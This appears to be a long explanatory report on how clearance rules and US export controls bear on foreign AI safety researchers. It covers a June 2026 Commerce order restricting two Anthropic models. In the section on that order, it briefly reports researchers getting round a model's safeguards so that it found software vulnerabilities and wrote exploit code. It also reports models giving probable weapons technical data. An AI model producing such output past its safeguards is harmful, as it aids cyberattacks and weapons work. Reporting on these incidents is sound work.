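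Testing whether an AI model could help build nuclear weapons is the clearest case for clearance, because governments classify much of what a tester would need to know. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, applies SEAD-4 to anyone seeking access to classified matter or special nuclear material, such as plutonium. An evaluator would need clearance to check a model's answers against real weapons designs, but not to ask it questions from published physics textbooks, though the textbook questions would reveal less about whether the model could help a weapons programme. In Britain, officers posted to the Atomic Weapons Establishment need DV, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*, and a visiting AI researcher with similar access presumably would too.

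Only some chemical and biological tests require clearance. Much of the relevant science is in open journals, and NIST's job designing security tests for biological models lists no clearance requirement. Testers need clearance when they use classified assessments of what hostile states or terrorist groups are trying to make.

### The American AI Security Act

A bill in Congress would give the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, a much larger part in testing AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before first release and after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans.

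The NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A company could generally release its model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The current arrangement, under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, is voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

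Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances holds for tests that depend on classified intelligence, which uncleared evaluators cannot see. But many tests do not, and AISI does not make clearance a standard condition of joining its cyber team. The lack of clearances is also partly the government's choice, since outside evaluators can obtain clearance only if an agency sponsors them. Executive Order 12968 would allow agencies to include METR's or Apollo's American staff in classified tests.

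The bill would matter more for foreign researchers. The NSA presumably requires nearly all its staff to have clearance, so US citizens would run almost all of the tests that decide whether a model may be released. Non-citizens could still test the same models for the companies or for independent evaluators, but they would have less influence over the decision. The bill is with two House committees and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

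### How clearance affects applicants A to D

Applicant A, the Chinese citizen on a US work visa, has almost no prospect of American clearance. Britain is a slow and uncertain alternative. AISI could probably hire A for a technical role that needs only BPSS, but A would arrive with no British residence. After two years A might reach AISI's lower residence figure for CTC and SC, and officials would then examine A's Chinese connections. No general rule bars Chinese citizens from SC, but departments must respect agreements to protect allies' secrets, which could rule A out of posts that use American intelligence.

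Applicant B has a green card, which does not make B eligible for a clearance. B can usually become a US citizen after five years of permanent residence, and would then be in much the same position as D.

Applicant C is an Indian citizen whose difficulty is having been in London for only one year. The UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) allows a department to accept the risk of hiring someone with a short history in the UK. C would have to account for time spent abroad and might need an Indian police certificate. C could then start in an AISI role that needs only BPSS and build up residence there. C would meet the two-year figure for SC after one more year, but would normally have to wait four years for the security engineering post. DV could take between four and nine years, depending on which of AISI's figures applies. The Turing Institute would not count C's earlier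 years in India, which is not in NATO.

Applicant D, the US citizen born in China, can apply for American clearance at once, but D's parents still live in China. Under Guideline B, officials would consider the parents' jobs, any links they have to the Chinese state, how often D speaks to them and whether D reports those contacts fully. D's best answer to these concerns is probably a long record of work, family and commitments in the United States. SEAD-4 forbids discrimination by national origin, so D's birthplace should not count by itself. In practice, the rule on foreign relatives mostly affects people with backgrounds like D's, and because officials must resolve doubts against the candidate, D could be denied clearance without having done anything wrong.

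At the Turing Institute, D's years in America, a NATO country, would help with the residence requirement, but the institute's partners could still keep D off the work because D was born in China.

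## Deemed exports: when showing technology to a foreign colleague needs a licence

Security clearance rules do not cover most AI company secrets, but US export law can. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence first. The company would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), or to the State Department if the technology is military and falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

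### Technology and source code

The deemed export rule, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers only "technology" and source code. In its answers to common questions, BIS defines technology as information needed to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. A general understanding of how neural networks behave hardly fits that definition unless it helps someone make or run a particular product.

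The deemed export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign employee use a compiled program without making a deemed export. Under a separate rule, sharing encryption source code inside the US counts as an export only if the recipient is a foreign country's embassy or affiliate, which helps foreign engineers who work on AI companies' security.

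Much of the technology covered by the EAR needs no licence. The Commerce Control List lists the technologies that need one for at least some countries. Anything covered by the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and employers can normally share it with foreign staff. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that AI models, algorithms and training data may count as software or technology under export controls. But most software and technology entries on export-control lists relate to particular controlled items, and a method for making a chatbot more honest relates to none of them.

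### What counts as a release

A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. Walking past a screen counts only if the screen reveals the technology. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models.

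A company needs the same authorisation to give someone a password or decryption key as to give them the technology it protects, if the company knows that doing so will lead to an unauthorised release. A foreign employee who can reach only a properly encrypted copy, without the means to decrypt it, has not received the technology.

A safety researcher's legal position therefore depends on how they work with a model. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, direct access to the weights probably releases the model, but typing prompts probably does not, because the user never sees the weights or code.

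### Which country the release counts towards

The EAR go by a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so permanent residence can matter more than citizenship. In one of BIS's examples, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British, even after he comes to the United States, as long as he keeps that status. If a person's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

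Employment can override these rules. BIS also gives the example of an Indian working at an American firm while on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List of restricted foreign bodies. Because he is still employed by that organisation, releasing technology to him counts as releasing it to his employer, so the American firm needs a licence even for technology it could freely send to India. The same would presumably apply to a visiting AI researcher on leave from a listed Chinese university.

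ITAR counts every country where the person is or was a citizen, or is now a permanent resident, according to a copy of the text checked in May 2025 by CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations. The State Department has proposed counting only current citizenships and residences, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but Boston College's guidance for its researchers still gives the wider rule.

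American export law also applies to releases abroad. If a US company sent controlled technology to UK AISI, that would be an export to Britain. If AISI then showed it to a Chinese employee in London, that would be a "deemed reexport" to China. The EAR waive the licence requirement for regular employees in several situations, provided that the employer has authority to hold the technology and guards against its diversion. For example, the waiver can apply if the employee holds a security clearance from the host government, or if the employer screens staff for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A Chinese researcher with British clearance could therefore find it easier to see some American technology in London than in San Francisco, where no such waiver exists.

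### Why most alignment research falls outside the rule

Published material is exempt. Under the EAR, technology or software is published once the public can get it with no restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a journal, a library, an open conference or a public website. The exemption can also cover unpublished drafts, so an author who intends to publish can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers.

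The other main exemption is for fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and are free to share. Companies can use it as well as universities. If a Chinese member of a company's alignment team helps develop a test for deceptive behaviour in models, and the team means to publish it, colleagues can discuss the method and its results with her freely. Even if the company later keeps the method to itself, the method probably won't be on any control list.

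The exemption covers the results of research, not the controlled technology used to produce them. Even if an interpretability team publishes everything it finds, that doesn't exempt the unreleased weights it studies. If a company decides to keep a result confidential, that result becomes subject to the EAR again.

This matters for outside evaluators because they usually test models under an agreement with the developer. Researchers can keep the exemption if a sponsor reviews their paper only to protect patents or to remove confidential information that the sponsor supplied. If a developer counts as a sponsor, an evaluator whose contract allows only that kind of review could probably still claim the exemption. An evaluator who has promised to keep the findings secret could not claim it, at least until the promise expires. Federal scientists, including CAISI's researchers, can keep the exemption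 when their own agency reviews their work before publication.

ITAR has similar but narrower exemptions. They cover particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and fundamental research at universities, so material on a public website may be exempt from the EAR but not from ITAR. This makes little difference to alignment research, which rarely involves military technical data, but it can matter when someone tests a model's knowledge of weapons.

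### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" as part of a larger rule on AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control is numbered 4E091, in which 4 is the list's category for computers and E means technology.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) whose developers keep the weights private. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it required a licence to export those weights anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the main exceptions. Models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except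 to countries under an arms embargo. The control also covered some weights produced abroad with listed American chips, including those of models that someone had trained further or compressed.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would be rescinded. The law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the Under Secretary in charge of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

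The department has not completed the rescission. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reports in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that BIS sent the White House a final rule to undo parts of the AI Diffusion Rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew the proposed changes on 13 March. GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, that the AI Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect. It also found that the blanket policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The control on weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded, which matches the department's conduct but not the legal position.

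For now, BIS does not require a licence under 4E091 for a foreign researcher to work with closed weights. The law firm Pillsbury still advises exporters to check transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to act on a violation. If a company releases weights that would have needed a licence under the rule, a later administration could in principle pursue it, though the company could fairly reply that it relied on the government's announcement.

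### When a model's answer is controlled technology

Controls on weights don't settle how the law treats controlled information that a model produces. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already applies to a model's answers. Both codes define controlled information by its content and use, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system is technical data whether an engineer or a model produced it.

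The Law Reform Institute, whose research the article describes, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of equipment on the US Munitions List, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

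The test shows that a model can do this, but not how often. The institute didn't build anything from the answers to check them, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules. Accuracy could also matter legally, because a wrong design is arguably not information that anyone needs to build the item.

The article argues that a model's answers do not necessarily count as published just because the model learned largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no publication contains, and some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for public information. An answer to one user's prompt is also not available to the public, even if the model is.

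The article treats the company that built and runs the model as the exporter, because it controls who gets access, and the foreign user as only the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could break the law without intending to, even when a user has tricked the model. BIS and the State Department have not issued guidance on any of this.

The Harvard Law Review essay's doubts about model access don't defeat this argument, because the essay accepts that an answer, unlike the model, clearly reaches the user. It objects to treating access as an export merely because a model might later produce something controlled, since BIS has said that potential access is not a release. On this reading, a foreign employee can log in to an unreleased model without a licence, and the company needs one only when a controlled answer appears on the screen. The Commerce Department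 tried to control the models themselves in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which the next section covers.

### A foreign evaluator testing for weapons knowledge

Suppose a French chemist on a work visa joins the safety team of a San Francisco company. Her job is to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The company has not yet trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it answers nearly everything she asks.

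Most of the model's answers repeat textbooks and journal articles, which are exempt, and others are too vague to help anyone make anything. But one answer explains how to run a piece of controlled production equipment, with settings and fixes for common faults that the model has pieced together from many sources. No publication contains the whole procedure. If the answer counts as technology on the control list, the company is deemed to export it to France when a French colleague reads it.

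The fundamental research exemption won't help. A responsible team would not publish the procedure, and choosing to withhold it keeps it under the EAR.

Whether the company needs a licence depends on how the technology is classified. Under the EAR, it may not need one, or may be able to use an exception, because France is a close partner of the US. If the technology is classified as military technical data, ITAR applies and the company needs State Department authorisation. If the chemist was born a Chinese citizen and later became French, ITAR would also count the release as an export to China.

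An expert can need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and by then a foreign colleague who typed a question into an AI model has read the answer. Just Security notes that a company cannot always tell in advance which export-control code an answer will fall under.

The company could reduce the risk by having US citizens or green-card holders read the raw answers. The chemist would write the questions and the marking scheme, and see only the scores. The team would lose some of her expertise, because she may be the person best able to tell a working procedure from a plausible mistake.

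How seriously a company should take this risk is open to argument. The legal reasoning is coherent, but no court or agency has endorsed the interpretation it relies on. The penalties still give companies a reason to be careful. Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The largest cases it describes concern software and equipment for listed Chinese organisations, not what employees saw at work.

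### Applying for a licence

An employer must apply separately for each foreign person, and BIS returns any application that names more than one. The employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, a résumé, a letter of explanation and its technology control plan. The letter identifies the technology by its number on the control list, gives the exact location of the release and describes what the person will do with the technology more specifically than "for research purposes".

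The résumé includes the person's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residence, education, jobs, research, publications and any military service, including compulsory service. The company must explain any gaps. The résumé can also mention family or property in the United States. Only the most recent citizenship or residence determines whether the company needs a licence, but BIS considers the rest of the person's history when deciding whether to grant one.

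BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will go to unauthorised users or uses, and if the company accepts the conditions. The employee signs a promise not to pass the technology on without permission. The company reports every year on the employee's job and immigration status, and the licence lasts only as long as the visa and work permit remain valid.

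This procedure works better for a factory than for an AI company. A manufacturer knows which process an engineer will see and can look up its number. A company testing an unreleased model for weapons knowledge can't list the technology beforehand, because it is still trying to find out what the model can reveal.

Chinese citizens without a green card face the greatest difficulty. Under the EAR, companies can release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but a Just Security article finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The company must apply for a licence and keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Under ITAR, the policy is to refuse the licence. According to the article, companies will therefore probably keep some Chinese staff out of work that tries to get weapons information out of models, such as certain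 chemical and nuclear tests, without barring them from the models altogether.

Advanced chips are an exception. Since October 2022, companies have not needed a licence to release technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the US, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in a summary of an Inspector General's report. A Chinese engineer in California may see chip designs that her employer could not send to Shanghai. The Inspector General concluded that BIS could do more to prevent unauthorised releases to China.

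Official figures don't show how long an application for an employee takes or how often BIS refuses one. BIS's annual report gives processing times for all licences together, and most of these presumably cover goods. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, which it describes as well within the 90-day statutory benchmark and close to the 60 days of 2024. BIS was faster in 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

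Some companies report much longer waits. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years, whereas 56% of companies in its survey said that similar licences had taken one to three months before the current administration. The council represents American companies that do business in China and wants faster licensing. Its members are mostly exporters rather than employers seeking permission for one colleague.

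Older figures on China also combine every kind of licence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 24,048 applications for exports to China from fiscal year 2018 to 2022. BIS approved 17,801 in the same period, or about 74%. The inspectors checked 76 of the approvals and found no violations. Most of the applications predate the tighter controls of recent years, so the approval rate probably overstates a Chinese researcher's chances today.

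### What a technology control plan contains

BIS looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment to following export law, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and company self-evaluation.

Most of these measures would be familiar at any aerospace firm. Managers take responsibility for the plan, locked rooms and separate networks protect the controlled work, and staff learn which conversations to avoid. The company also tests whether people follow the plan.

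Information security is the part of a conventional plan that an AI company needs to change most. Such a plan records who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends recording what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. These records would help a company find a controlled release and report it to the government, but they would also be sensitive because they would bring together the model's most dangerous answers.

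Employers screen staff to decide who gets access to which technology. Just Security draws on an ITAR provision under which nationality alone does not bar someone from military technology. Employers instead check for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, business ties and similar signs of risk. Screening does not replace a licence where the law requires one. It must also comply with employment law, because a company that refuses to hire foreigners and cites export control as the reason risks a discrimination claim.

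### Why the rule separates applicants A and B

Applicants A and B are both Chinese citizens, but A has only a work visa and B has a green card.

A can do most safety work without a licence, including alignment research meant for publication and interpretability work with published methods on open models. A can also see advanced chip technology under the 2022 exclusion. BIS doesn't currently enforce the control on closed weights, though a cautious employer might limit A's access to them. A is most likely to lose work that involves testing models for weapons knowledge. If a model's answer is controlled under the EAR, the company probably needs a licence for A, but if it falls under ITAR, the company should expect to be refused one.

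If A had become a permanent resident of Britain before taking the American job, A would count as British under the EAR but still as Chinese under ITAR.

B can do the same work, read every answer in the weapons test and handle the weights without an export licence. B's relatives in China, former employers and military service do not change this, although a company could consider them in its own vetting. A's licence application would include the same details about A.

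If A has a licence and then gets a green card, the company uploads a copy of the card with its next yearly report, and BIS stops asking for reports.

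## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a government licence before it could let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. The requirement covered the company's foreign employees in the United States, whatever their job or home country. Anthropic learned of it from a private letter, and no published regulation mentioned either model.

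### What the administration had already considered

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that officials had earlier discussed a broader ban, which would have barred foreign employees at US AI companies from the most advanced models. Just Security, citing that report, says industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. The administration has not published the proposal, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered green-card holders or made exceptions for safety staff.

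Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed version as scaled back. It is not clear whether the May draft included the ban on foreign employees.

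The signed version, Executive Order 14409, mainly aims to protect computer systems from AI-enabled attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

Around 5 June Trump issued a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the defence and energy secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming and "assisting with personnel vetting".

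The memorandum does not mention foreign employees or explain what the vetting help would involve. Officials could presumably check a candidate against intelligence files that private employers cannot see. Just Security argues that this would make it easier for companies to keep foreign staff on advanced models, but a week later Commerce made it much harder.

### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

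Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

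Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to officials, and Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. There may have been another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. No second source has publicly confirmed this.

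At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item. The main requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get an individual licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

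Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the order covered "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes green-card holders. Lutnick's term, "foreign person", excludes them under export law. If Commerce meant the legal term, applicant A, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, would have lost access as an Anthropic employee, as would a British or Canadian engineer on a work visa. Applicant B, the Chinese citizen with a green card, could have kept it.

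### Negotiation and withdrawal, 13 to 30 June

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened before the letter. Sacks said officials had told Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to a summary of press coverage in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

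Anthropic later tested the bypass. It said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the results address the main weakness in the government's case, because restricting Fable 5 would achieve little if anyone could get the same help from other models.

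On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the legal basis of the order and whether other AI developers had received similar letters. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government later that month.

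Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, the deadline the House members had set. According to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was meant for the general public. Axios gives no reason for the difference. Perhaps Commerce wanted people defending critical systems to have Mythos 5 back while it was still negotiating over Fable 5's safeguards.

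Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick said in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

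### How the order differed from the deemed-export rule

Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, a company considers which technology a foreign employee will see and which country the employee counts as belonging to. The June letter required a licence regardless of either. A foreign employee needed one to check whether Fable 5 flattered its users or to test it on weapons design. Canadians needed one as well as Chinese citizens, although Commerce lets companies share much controlled technology with Canadians without a licence.

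The letter also went beyond the January 2025 control on AI models, which covers only their weights. Most users of Fable 5 never receive the weights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export.

Companies could not have prepared for the restriction by reading the regulations, because it applied to two named products and Commerce had published no technical threshold. Ordinary controls set a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, so a company can check whether its next model is covered.

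A technology control plan would not have helped much either, because such plans are designed for controlled items that are few and easy to separate. When the controlled item is the model that a whole team is testing, the company could comply only by taking the team's foreign members off the project. It would also have to find every indirect route to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that coding tools, internal software and automated agents may all send requests to a restricted model. A foreign researcher at an outside evaluator could have used Fable 5 through a coding assistant without knowing it.

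### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

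Mayer Brown doubts that either provision authorizes an order as broad as the letter. The legal definition of technology requires it to be needed for some item, and Lutnick did not identify one for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

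The firm also objects to the order's scope. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreign person. Commerce could reply that intelligence services work through people in third countries, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade. This is a better argument for restricting customers, who may be hard to identify, than for restricting Anthropic's engineers, whose identities the company already knew and whose work it could monitor.

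Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities support the government's finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Commerce's powers look broad enough at first glance to cover AI systems, but that how they apply to a model that stays on American servers is unsettled.

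Congress also questioned the procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to approve an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call from Jassy. He said the decision rested on a risk evaluation, and that CAISI, not BIS, does such evaluations.

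House members had asked in June whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer leaves that question open. He described the usual practice for is-informed letters, which may be enough for the military-intelligence rule, but Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power, which has its own procedure.

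Legion's lawsuit might have led to a ruling on these points, since the company argued that the order exceeded the government's authority. But Commerce lifted the controls within about a week of the suit becoming public, so the court probably has little left to decide.

### What is known about foreign staff

Very little is known about how the order affected the people it barred. Just Security reports that Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees' access to the models. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. There appears to be no public first-hand account from any of them, no public figure for how many lost access, and no public information on whether Anthropic applied for licences on their behalf.

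No published account describes what happened to Anthropic's foreign red-teamers or alignment researchers during those weeks, so the effects on them have to be inferred from the terms of the letter. To answer the government's concerns, Anthropic had to reproduce the Amazon bypass, compare Fable 5 with other models and train a new classifier. Without a licence, a foreign researcher could not lawfully have run the bypass on Fable 5. She could have run the comparison tests on older models or worked on parts of the classifier that did not involve using Fable 5, but her American colleagues would have had to do the rest.

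In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Some of them were presumably foreign nationals, in which case the order took them off that work while the government was pressing Anthropic to repair the safeguards.

Outside testers would have had the same problem. UK AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The letter covered every destination, so AISI could not have tested the repaired version without a licence. There is no public account of whether it lost access. The second letter probably did not help AISI, because Anthropic describes the organisations approved on 26 June as American and was still negotiating access for international partners at the end of the month.

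Staff at other companies worried that they would be next. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, messaged employees that weekend to say the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI, which attributes the message to The Information's reporting, says he was still trying to work out what the order meant for the rest of the industry.

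### After the withdrawal

The administration has continued to threaten restrictions. Kessler said at the July hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer stayed outside the process in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

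A second order might hit foreign staff and users harder than the first. HSF Kramer notes that during the June restrictions, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that can sort its users by nationality can block foreign nationals without switching a model off for everyone. That would spare American customers, but it would also remove much of the commercial pressure that helped end the June order in under three weeks.

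The administration has also influenced model releases without sending a letter. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

The executive order gave federal agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. The administration has since drawn up a framework for frontier models but had not published it by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models however carefully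 it vets its staff.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published rule on when a foreign employee needs a licence to use a frontier model, or published ban like the one officials reportedly considered in the spring. The deadline for the vetting partnerships passed in early October, but no company is publicly known to have received help through them.

A restriction could still exist without the public knowing. The national security memorandum called for a classified annex, the framework for frontier models remains unpublished, and the June letter became public so quickly only because Anthropic announced it the same evening. Commerce may have told the House members whether other developers received letters, but it has not said so publicly. A company that hires a foreign safety researcher to work on its next model therefore cannot find out beforehand whether she will be allowed to use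 it.

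## Espionage cases and staff vetting at AI companies

There is little public evidence of AI company staff working for a foreign government, though in June Commerce acted as though any foreign employee of Anthropic might pass its models to a foreign military. US prosecutors have brought prominent cases against a Chinese engineer at Google and a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, but by December 2026 no court had found that either man acted for a foreign state. Both had green cards at the time of the conduct, so the deemed-export rule did not cover them.

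### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the US in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models, and Google gave him access to confidential information about them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises his 2024 indictment.

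Ding uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors alleged that he avoided Google's leak-detection system by copying material into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

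Three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent nearly five months in China the following winter and met investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either business. When he was in China again that December, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

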